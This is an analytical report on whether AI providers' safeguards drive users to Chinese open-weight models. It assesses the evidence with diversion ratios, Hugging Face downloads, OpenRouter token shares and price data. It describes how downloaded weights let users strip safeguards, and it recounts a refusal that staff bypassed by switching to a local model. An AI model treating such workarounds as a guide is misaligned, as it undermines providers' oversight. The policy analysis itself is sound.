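# Do AI safeguards push users to foreign open-weight models? The measured evidence

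## What substitution means and what would count as evidence of it

Safeguards are measures that AI providers use to block or limit some uses of their models for safety reasons. For example, a model may refuse to help with malware, or the provider may pass a risky request to a weaker model. Governments also sometimes limit access to a model on safety or security grounds, and the term "safety constraint" covers both these limits and providers' safeguards. Critics object that safety constraints achieve little because users who run into them switch to models the constraints don't cover. Economists call this substitution, which means using one model instead of the one the user would otherwise have used. In this debate, the constrained models are mostly American and the alternatives are mostly Chinese, and most of the Chinese models are free for anyone to download.

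Some users certainly switch. Researchers need to measure how many do, and how many of those would have switched anyway for a lower price or a better model.

### Closed, downloadable and foreign models

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their most powerful models secret. Users reach these closed models by sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or licenses. Because requests go through the provider, it can screen them, suspend accounts or tighten a safeguard when a new risk appears.

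An open-weight model's developer has published its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy and modify it. Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that users can also remove the safeguards. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to such models, and that no one can withdraw weights once released. Supporters of open weights concede much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by that August, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

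A model developed abroad can run in the United States. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek available in its Ohio data centers (*DeepSeek, OpenAI, and Qwen models available in Amazon Bedrock in additional Regions*, 2025). A few months later it added newer Chinese models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, to the same service (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). AWS tells customers that their data stay in the region they choose and that the model's developer does not receive them. A Chicago firm that uses DeepSeek this way sends nothing to China, and an American rule that applied to hosting companies would cover the model.

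The same firm could instead use DeepSeek's own app, which is foreign in both respects. Germany's data protection authority found in 2025 that the app unlawfully transfers German users' data to servers in China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observes that Western measures against Chinese models have targeted hosted services like this one. The firm could also download the weights and run them in its own building, where a regulator would have the most difficulty seeing what it does.

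### The claim

In its strongest form, the argument is that safeguards burden legitimate users with refused requests, delays, worse answers or flagged accounts, and that these users can download a capable open-weight model instead. Those who lose little by switching will therefore switch. Once they run the weights on their own machines, neither the provider nor the regulator can restore the safeguard or monitor what they do. The safeguard then barely changes the amount of risky use, and domestic developers lose customers.

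In one real instance of substitution, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use closed models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The log was full of genuine attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. The case prompted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to comment in July 2026. He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do, and thought such limits only made the United States less competitive (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

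This case shows that a refusal can lead a user to switch to a local model, but not how often that happens, because we don't know how many other users met a refusal that month and did something else. The refusal also wasn't the only reason a local model appealed to Hugging Face, which counted it as a second benefit that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. The company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

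*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative sends demand to informal channels and to "providers outside Western regulatory frameworks". Most of its evidence does not measure this shift. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which concerns hardware, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whose organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those tools may well have been American chatbots, and the survey counted organizations, so it doesn't show how much use moved or where it went. Gomes also makes a testable prediction that a larger share of activity will stay where auditors can see it if the restriction comes with a monitored and subsidized alternative.

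These writers have different constraints in mind. Sacks was attacking safeguards on closed models. Microsoft and its co-signatories warn that premature restrictions on open models would "drive innovation overseas", a prediction about where developers work as much as about what users choose. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a third argument that is easily confused with substitution. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. That could be true even if no American user ever switched, because the malicious actors may never have been customers of an American company.

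### What a constrained user can do

Whether substitution has occurred depends on where users go, and they have more choices than staying put or downloading a Chinese model. The easiest is often to rephrase the request or explain its purpose. Some providers also give special access to defensive security researchers. Users can also accept a fallback, the model that answers when the one they requested is blocked or unavailable. When a US government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 away from all customers for 19 days in the summer of 2026, many of its users moved to Opus 4.8 from the same company, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026).

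A user can also switch to a domestic rival, which may take minutes for developers who already multihome, meaning that they use several providers at once. Another option is a domestic open-weight model. OpenAI publishes some, and in July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling. The Atlantic Council describes Inkling as the strongest open-weight release from a Western lab, though still behind the leading Chinese models in raw capability. The user can instead choose a foreign open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, or use it through a domestic host or the foreign company's service. Finally, the user can give up or do the work without AI, which economists call the outside option. If the request was dangerous, this is the outcome the safeguard is meant to produce.

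Only one of these choices adds to the use of foreign models. The substitution claim needs it to be a common one.

### Diversion and leakage

Antitrust economists face a similar problem when two companies want to merge, since they need to know how many customers who abandon one company's product would turn to the other's. Their measure is the diversion ratio, which Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define as the number of switchers divided by the number of leavers. For a constrained model *j* and an alternative *k*:

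**D(j→k) = (use of k with the constraint − use of k without it) ÷ (use of j without the constraint − use of j with it)**

Conlon and Mortimer start from a price increase, but they show that a diversion ratio can also be derived from a fall in quality or the removal of a product. A safeguard resembles a fall in quality for certain requests, and a suspension is a removal. The ratios for all alternatives, including the outside option, add up to one. The formula doesn't count users who rephrase a request and get an answer, because they never left.

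The leakage rate adds up the diversion ratios toward models that the constraint cannot reach:

**Leakage rate = sum of D(j→k) over every model k outside the constraint's reach**

Suppose people use a domestic model for 100 units of work a month, and a new safeguard removes 10 of them. Of those 10, six go to the same provider's older model, two go to a domestic rival, one goes to a foreign model, and one disappears. The diversion ratio toward the foreign model is 10 percent. The leakage rate is also 10 percent if the regulator's authority covers both domestic providers.

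The leakage rate depends on which companies the safeguard binds, so anyone who quotes a rate has to state this. If the safeguard is one company's private policy and the rival has nothing like it, the rival's two units also count as leakage, and the rate is 30 percent. If the foreign model runs in Ohio under a rule that binds hosting companies, nothing has leaked.

The amount of use that moves abroad is the amount the constraint removes multiplied by the leakage rate. Here that is 10 units times 10 percent, or one unit of the original hundred. Even with a leakage rate of 80 percent, a filter that drove away one request in ten thousand would shift less than one ten-thousandth of all use.

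If the foreign developer also cuts its price that month and the cut brings in 30 units of new use, a before-and-after comparison will show foreign use rising by 31 units. Attributing the whole rise to the safeguard, which caused one unit of it, gives an estimate 31 times too high. This mistake is easy to catch because 31 units gained against 10 lost implies a leakage rate of 310 percent, and no more users can arrive from a model than have left it. The error from a smaller price cut would be harder to notice. If the cut brought in four units, the same calculation would give a leakage rate of 50 percent, which looks reasonable but is five times the true rate. The price cut may also draw users away from the domestic model, in which case the loss attributed to the safeguard is wrong too.

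Even perfect data would not yield a single substitution rate. Conlon and Mortimer show that a product's diversion ratio depends on which buyers a change displaces. In one set of automobile data, the estimated share of departing buyers who would choose the outside option was about 30 percent lower when a car was removed entirely than when its price rose slightly. Suspending an AI model displaces all its users, most of whom do ordinary work, while a filter on hacking-related requests displaces security researchers and some attackers, who have much stronger reasons to want a model without filters. A low leakage rate for the suspension therefore would not show that the filter's rate is low, and Hugging Face's experience is little evidence of how an accountant would respond.

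### Which evidence recovers the counterfactual

All of these formulas depend on how much people would have used each model without the constraint. Nobody observes this counterfactual, and the available kinds of evidence differ mainly in how well they let us estimate it.

Natural experiments provide the best evidence of substitution. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes some people's options regardless of their wishes, so those who lose an option don't differ from the rest because they chose to leave. The Fable 5 suspension qualifies, since *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* describes it as "set from outside regardless of what users wanted". Such events still need a comparison group, because demand keeps changing while they last. Forlini dates both the order against Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.2 to June 2026, so a rise in the use of Chinese models that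 month would have had at least two possible causes. A short interruption can also understate the effect of a permanent rule, because a company that would need half a year to rebuild its software around another model is unlikely to start for a 19-day suspension.

Demand models rank second as evidence. An analyst uses past choices to estimate how users weigh price, quality and other features, then calculates where they would go if one feature changed. In principle, this separates the effect of a safeguard from that of a price cut in the same month, but the answer depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Conlon and Mortimer found that small changes in a model's form could greatly alter the estimated share of people who give up rather than switch, even while its price elasticities (the percentage change in use that follows a one percent change in price) looked stable. Experiments can test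 a model's predictions. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix viewers, compared the diversion ratios its model predicted with those from experiments and found a correlation of 0.86. A demand model for AI would deserve much more trust if it had passed such a test. Not everyone would rank this method second. The economist Jerry Hausman, whom Conlon and Mortimer cite, has argued that a full demand model is the only acceptable source of a diversion ratio.

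Stated reasons are weaker evidence, but they address the right question. Britain's competition authority asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) lists such surveys among the standard sources, along with companies' internal documents. But people predict their own behavior imperfectly, and some have a stake in the answer. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack. He was speaking from experience, but he also runs a business built around open models. Anthropic has a stake too, because it sells closed models.

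Market shares rank last as evidence because they record what people use, not what they would otherwise have used. Hall reports that Chinese open-weight models held seven of the top ten places on one American marketplace in August 2026, but that figure is compatible with any leakage rate. Antitrust agencies that lack better data are thought to assume that customers who leave a product spread over the alternatives in proportion to existing market shares. If the constrained model had 40 percent of a market and foreign models had 30 percent, half of the users who left would go to foreign models under that assumption (30 out of the remaining 60). The assumption holds only if users of the constrained model rank the alternatives as everybody else does. Loyal customers of an American provider may be far less willing than the average user to switch to a Chinese model, and people whom a cybersecurity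 filter has just turned away may be far more willing.

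## What download and token counts show

Market shares show when use of Chinese models grew and give some idea of who uses them, but they can't be used to measure a leakage rate. Most published figures come from two companies. Hugging Face counts downloads of open-weight models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models through one interface, counts tokens, the units of text providers use to measure and bill usage. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

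Chinese models overtook American ones in Hugging Face downloads in the summer of 2025, and in tokens used by OpenRouter's American business customers in March 2026. Both changes came before the US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the servers that hold a model's files. This counts both a person trying out a model on a laptop and a script that fetches the same model every night to test other software. Programmers tend to use small models for these tests because they need little computing power, so small models get many automated downloads. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

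That example comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025), which tried to remove such noise from Hugging Face's download history for June 2020 to August 2025. The data include at most one download per user per model per day and exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The main analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because automated requests make up much of the traffic to old models.

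Even after this cleaning, 2,875 of the remaining 851,000 models accounted for about half of all downloads. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention that January.

Download counts can also greatly understate how much a model is used. A company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand servers and answer millions of requests with it. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

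A bigger problem for the substitution claim is that download counts exclude closed models, such as Claude and OpenAI's most powerful models, because nobody can download them. Chinese downloads have overtaken American ones mostly because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama models, which are also open-weight. A developer who ran Llama on their own machine had no closed provider's filter to escape by switching to Qwen.

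### Why the published shares differ

Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1 percent of recent downloads to Chinese developers and 15.8 percent to American developers. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent in its spring report on the state of open source. Lambert and Brand's totals imply an even higher share. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Chinese models gained about 1,053 million downloads, American models 546 million and European models 98 million.

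| Count | Period | What it covers | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | Models of every kind created in that year, with repeated downloads removed | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Year before March 2026 | Downloads on the site | 41% | Below 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | March 2025 to March 2026 | About 1,500 mainstream language models | 62% | 32% |

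The gap between 17 and 41 percent probably comes more from different denominators than from different dates. In Longpre and colleagues' count, 57.6 percent of downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups, which the researchers assigned to no country. Of the remaining downloads, China has 40 percent and the United States 37 percent. Hugging Face doesn't say what its 41 percent is a share of, but it reports that, over the years, about half of all downloads have gone to models with no clear home country. If that also held for the past year and the 41 percent referred to all downloads, only about 9 percent would be left for the United States and everyone else. The 41 percent is more likely a share of downloads of models with a known home country.

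Many of the models not assigned to a country were originally Chinese or American. For example, lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into formats that run easily on ordinary computers, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads in the most recent year Longpre and colleagues studied. Someone who downloads its version of a Qwen model is using a Chinese model, but the ranking counts the download under lmstudio-community.

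Lambert and Brand get a higher Chinese share because they count a narrower set of models. They leave out image generators and the models that search engines use to compare texts, and they track only the main releases of known organizations. Their count starts later, when Qwen was growing fastest, and for most of the period it includes repeated automated requests. It is still the most relevant of the three counts to whether safeguards push users to foreign models, because users replacing Claude would not choose an image generator. China leads the United States in all three counts, though by little more than one percentage point in Longpre and colleagues' data.

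### Small models and modified models

Chinese language models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million, about 82 percent of the Chinese total.

Much of Qwen's lead comes from models too small to replace a leading closed model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models received 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The smallest of the six, with 0.6 billion parameters, had 108 million downloads by May. The most popular version of Z.ai's GLM-5, a predecessor of the model that Hugging Face used after the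 break-in, had 7.9 million.

Models with a few hundred million parameters are useful for tagging documents or improving search, but they would be little help to a security analyst whose request Claude has refused. Only downloads of the largest models could reflect such refusals, and these are a small part of the total.

To compare models of different sizes more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a successful model in the same size class:

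**Relative adoption = downloads of the model *t* days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class *t* days after release**

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked model at the same age. Several American models scored well above 1. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 11 after 60 days. Among Chinese models, GLM-5 scored 7.4 after 90 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the older GLM 4.7 never reached 1. These Chinese models belong to a larger size class, so their scores can't be compared directly with the American ones. Still, the scores indicate that many people will download a large American model when a good one is available, so some users who leave a closed model could switch to an American open-weight model.

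Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, which are models made by adapting an existing one. Chinese models were the basis of 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026, nearly all of them built on Qwen. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, then fell to 11 percent. Adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it, so a derivative is better evidence that somebody used the model. However, Lambert and Brand found that spam had distorted the count for June 2024. Like download counts, derivative counts only compare open-weight models with each other.

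### American companies on OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to both closed and open-weight models, so its data could in principle show use moving from one kind to the other. In July 2026 CNBC published the share of American companies' tokens on the platform that went to Chinese models. According to Quartz's (2026) summary, that share was 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 and averaged 11 percent over the twelve months before it surged. From 8 February 2026 it was above 30 percent every week, with a peak of 46 percent.

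According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, the share tripled between mid-January and July, which implies about 19 percent in January. The article also reports that Chinese models passed American ones among these companies in March.

Estimates for July range from 57 to 63 percent, and about 60 percent is a fair summary. Fortune (2026) gave 57 percent for one week. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60 percent and an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of the month. Wallstreetcn calls 58 percent a record but also mentions the earlier 63 percent, which is consistent only if the two figures are averages over different periods.

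The figures for autumn 2026 cover all of OpenRouter's customers. In the week that ended on 22 November, six of the nine most used models were Chinese and three were American, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The Chinese models processed 111.2 trillion tokens and the American ones 19.2 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore had 85 percent of the top nine's tokens, but 53 percent of the platform's total of 210 trillion. The article doesn't give the nationality of the lower-ranked models that processed the other 80 trillion, so the Chinese share of all tokens was between 53 and 91 percent.

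The same calculation gives a minimum share of 48 percent for a week in September, using figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). For a week in October, it gives a minimum of 50 percent, using figures from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. These minimums can't be compared with the 60 percent for American companies in July, so they don't show whether the American companies' share has risen or fallen since.

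### What OpenRouter's tokens represent

OpenRouter handles only 1 to 2 percent of the world's language-model tokens, according to a rough estimate from February in TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). At 2 percent, a swing of 50 percentage points on OpenRouter would equal one percentage point of world use. The platform has grown a great deal since February, so its share may now be larger.

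OpenRouter's customers also differ from the rest of the market. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic, or through a cloud provider such as AWS, doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Developers have more reason to use OpenRouter if they want to compare prices or try a model that few other platforms offer. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures, partly because the figures are skewed toward models that developers can't get through an interface elsewhere.

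Download and token counts also leave out consumer apps. Counting visits to chatbot websites, including DeepSeek's own, would capture some of that use but would miss the software that companies build on the models.

Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from only 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. Over the same months, the Chinese share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter tripled. The token share could have grown faster because a small group of firms moved a large part of its work to Chinese models, or because firms that already used them heavily began using them far more.

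American models have lost share on OpenRouter, but their use has grown. The three American models in the top nine processed 19.2 trillion tokens in that November week, while all models on the platform processed about 7.2 trillion in a week a year earlier. American models might have grown faster without Chinese competition. But the six Chinese models' 111 trillion weekly tokens would all have gone to American models only if customers had been willing to pay American prices for all of them.

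Much of the new use comes from agents, programs that call a model over and over to finish a task. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), accounts that behave like agents sent 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. An agent usually sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a human user, and 99 percent of agents' tokens were input. If a company moves one busy coding agent to DeepSeek, most of its tokens may go to a Chinese model even though its employees still use Claude.

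Tokens that a developer gives away can inflate a model's count, but they don't explain OpenRouter's overall growth. OpenRouter reports that paid tokens alone grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026.

Open-weight models processed 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025, but closed models still receive nearly three quarters of the money. These figures imply that customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models. OpenRouter also reports that paid spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, so spending on closed models would have grown about sixfold even if they had received all the money in January. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, since OpenAI and Nvidia publish them too, but most of the money for closed models goes to American companies.

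Dollars are the better measure of whether safeguards drive customers away from American developers, and on OpenRouter those developers' revenue has kept growing. Tokens come closer to measuring how much activity takes place outside a closed provider's monitoring, though neither unit separates dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

The substitution argument is strongest for models that people run on their own machines. OpenRouter doesn't count that use, and Hugging Face records at most the download. For example, OpenRouter's totals don't include the analysis that Hugging Face ran after its break-in.

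Much of the Chinese-model use that OpenRouter counts may be within reach of American regulators. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some users host the models themselves, but many pay hosting services such as OpenRouter and Featherless to keep their data in the United States.

### The timing of the rise

These flaws don't cast doubt on the direction of the trend. Lambert and Brand found that the available measures of use move closely with downloads, though individual models can diverge widely. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, went from nothing to 27 percent of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads. The trend's dates are therefore still worth comparing with those of the known constraints.

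| Date | Use of Chinese models | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | DeepSeek releases R1 in January |
| Late July 2025 | Chinese language models pass American ones in cumulative downloads | |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 19% of American companies' tokens | |
| From 8 February 2026 | More than 30% every week, peaking at 46% | Agents overtake people in tokens used on OpenRouter on 6 February |
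| March 2026 | Chinese models pass American ones among American companies | |
| June 2026 | Still within the 30 to 46% range | US order against Claude Fable 5; Z.ai releases GLM-5.2; OpenAI holds back several models under government pressure |
| July 2026 | 57 to 63% | Restrictions on Fable 5 over by early July; Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |

Some commentators see a causal link. Park argues on the news site Forkast that the CNBC figures show a contradiction in how the federal government controls access to AI. Quartz reports that the disputes in June left many businesses looking for alternatives.

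The Chinese share of American companies' tokens rose from 4.5 percent to more than 30 percent by early February, four months before the June order, so the order can't have caused that increase. This was nearly half of the total rise to about 60 percent. The portion that came before June may be larger, because the peak of 46 percent could have occurred in any week of the spring. For the whole platform, CodeSOTA (2026) also found an early rise, with Chinese developers' share of the top nine's tokens growing from 15 to 52 percent in the year to April.

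The earliest part of the shift took place among open-weight models. In monthly figures Lambert and Brand obtained for the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Llama's share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Closed providers' filters probably don't explain why customers left Llama, since it was never behind those filters. Lambert and Brand point to the quality of the new Chinese models, the best of which overtook the best American open models on two public rankings in late 2024.

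The timing is more consistent with an effect in the summer. The share rose from at most 46 percent in the spring series to at least 57 percent in July, and the rise began around the time of the suspension. But GLM-5.2 came out in the same month. Vercel, another company that gives developers access to many models, told CNBC that the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew about 80-fold in its first full week. The spring and July figures also come from different publications, which may have calculated them differently.

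Even if the suspension caused all of the largest possible jump, from 46 to 63 percent, and American companies made up all of OpenRouter's traffic, the effect would be small compared with the whole market. If OpenRouter carried 2 percent of the world's tokens, about a third of one percentage point of world use would have moved.

The share stayed well above its spring level after the restrictions ended. If the suspension had been the main cause, many customers would probably have come back once Fable 5 returned, unless they found they preferred the cheaper models. A monthly share doesn't show whether customers left because of the suspension and stayed away or were leaving anyway.

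Ordinary safeguards are harder to test this way because they have no single start date. Providers refuse requests every day and adjust their filters often, so any users they drive away would leave gradually and look like part of the general trend. Companies may also have moved early because they expected new restrictions. A better test would compare kinds of work. If filters on hacking-related requests push users toward Chinese models, the Chinese share should grow faster in security work than in translation, where the filters rarely matter but the price difference is just as large. The national shares calculated so far from OpenRouter's data combine all kinds of work.

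## How much of the shift price and quality explain

Users may be moving to Chinese open-weight models simply because those models are cheap and have become good enough. If so, most of the shift would have happened without safeguards. Several economists have estimated how AI customers respond to price and quality, mostly using OpenRouter data. None of them measured the effect of safeguards separately, but their estimates indicate how readily users switch from closed to open-weight models when price or quality changes.

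### The price gap

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. At equal scores, open-weight models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed ones. One reason is that hosts compete to sell the same open-weight model. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts, while most closed models had a single seller.

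The gap remained wide in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, collected July prices and the cost of running each model through the whole Intelligence Index. The cost of the full run is more informative than the listed price, because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer.

| Model | Type | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
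|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed, American | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed, American | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight, Chinese | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, Chinese | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much to run as Fable 5 and scored roughly five points lower. Kimi K3's price was much closer to those of American models, and it was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. Even so, its developer, Moonshot, had to pause new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. At least some customers were choosing a Chinese model for reasons other than a very low price.

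Avoiding Chinese servers does not cost much either. *The Open Weight Models that Matter* (Clark, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged 14 cents per million input tokens for its V4 Flash model and kept customers' data for training. Western hosts that don't train on the data charged about twice as much, still a small fraction of the price of a leading closed model.

American developers have responded with price cuts. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest version, by 80 percent and the mid-range Terra's by 20 percent. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the cuts to efficiency gains, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Prices for the top models have fallen less than Luna's. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are each a fifth cheaper than their predecessors, at $8 per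 million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026).

### Why most use stayed with closed models in 2025

Open-weight models did not take over OpenRouter in 2025, as they would have if price and test scores alone had determined which models people used. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open-weight share of tokens was "consistently below 30%", but their weekly series shows it rising from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and falling back to 25 percent in December. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed 80 percent of tokens on average, at six times the price of open models. Many users paid for a closed model when an open-weight one was cheaper and scored better on the tests. If all of them had switched, the average price paid would have fallen by more than 70 percent.

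Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons, including switching costs, brand loyalty and an aversion to foreign models, but their data can't separate them. Any effect of safeguards is also part of this unexplained remainder. Safeguards may have driven some users away from closed models in 2025, but the attractions of those models beyond price and test scores outweighed any such loss.

Taboga writes that customers who switch have to give up or rebuild saved conversations, configured tools, prompts tuned to one model, and a relationship with a supplier they can hold to a contract. One small part of this loss is easy to measure. When an agent continues a long session, the provider keeps the earlier text in a cache and bills it at a steep discount, whereas a new provider has to process everything from the beginning. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026)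 reports an experiment that sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model with a cache and a Qwen model without one. The Qwen request cost 13 times as much as the DeepSeek request for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as much for 200,000. The lost cache explained all of the difference, since Qwen was more than 40 percent cheaper when neither provider had a cache.

These ratios are large, but the sums are small. Sending 100,000 cached tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4 cents, and sending the same text uncached to GLM-5.2 costs 14 cents at its July list price. Ten cents would hardly deter a developer from switching after a refusal in the middle of a session. Rebuilding and retesting a company's software is probably a much bigger obstacle.

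Many customers already have an alternative set up. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that 70 percent of OpenRouter accounts use at least two providers. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy chatbot users, 82 percent had used two or more models in the previous six months. But customers who have a second model may use it very little. Demirer and colleagues also studied firms that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used only one model, and most of the others gave more than 90 percent of their work to one. Azure sold few closed models apart from OpenAI's at the time, so some of these firms may have been buying Claude elsewhere.

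Users who switch models often stay with the same developer. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other leading models changed little. These users chose to upgrade, so users whose requests a filter has blocked might behave differently.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Estimates from the platform therefore probably overstate how quickly large companies with negotiated contracts would switch.

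### How strongly users respond to price

A simple comparison of price and use is misleading because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day. The model is identical, so its quality can't explain why one host gets more business. They estimated an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that raises its price by 10 percent loses about 11 percent of its use. Without controls for the model or the host, the estimate was only −0.55.

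The −1.11 figure describes competition between hosts, such as two American companies that both host DeepSeek. It doesn't measure whether a Claude user would switch to DeepSeek, which is a much bigger change. Some of the response isn't the user's decision, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) directly addresses the choice between closed and open-weight models. The data cover 53 models over 27 weeks, from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, so changes over time made up only 0.02 percent of the price variation in the data. Lisk therefore grouped each developer's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value), 20 in total. A product's average price changes when the developer adds a model or when users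 move between the models in it, so grouping raised the share of price variation that came from changes over time to 23 percent.

Lisk then estimated a nested logit, a standard model of how buyers choose among products that fall into groups. For each product *j* in each week:

**ln s(j) − ln s(0) = α ln p(j) + σ ln s(j|g) + βX(j) + δ + ξ(j)**

- s(j) is the product's share of the market, and s(0) is the share of the outside option, which here means anything other than using these products on OpenRouter.
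- p(j) is the product's average price, and α measures how much users dislike a higher one.
- s(j|g) is the product's share within its group *g*, either closed or open-weight models.
- X(j) contains a quality score based on users' votes, whether the product is open-weight, and whether it is the developer's latest release.
- δ covers whatever affects all products in a given week, and ξ(j) covers everything about demand for the product that the data don't record.

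The key number is σ, which measures how separate the two groups are. If σ is 0, users who leave a product spread across all the alternatives in proportion to market share. As σ approaches 1, almost all of them switch to another product in the same group.

Lisk couldn't estimate α and σ just by comparing prices and shares. A developer may charge more for a product because it is popular, and a product's average price falls when its users move to a cheaper model within it. Lisk therefore used instruments, which are variables that affect price or a product's position in its group but should have no other influence on demand. These were the number of rival products, the number of rivals in the same group, the combined quality scores of those rivals, and the combined scores of the developer's other products. They predict prices well, but they are valid only if developers don't time their releases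 to match changes in demand that the model doesn't include, which is a strong assumption in such a fast-growing market.

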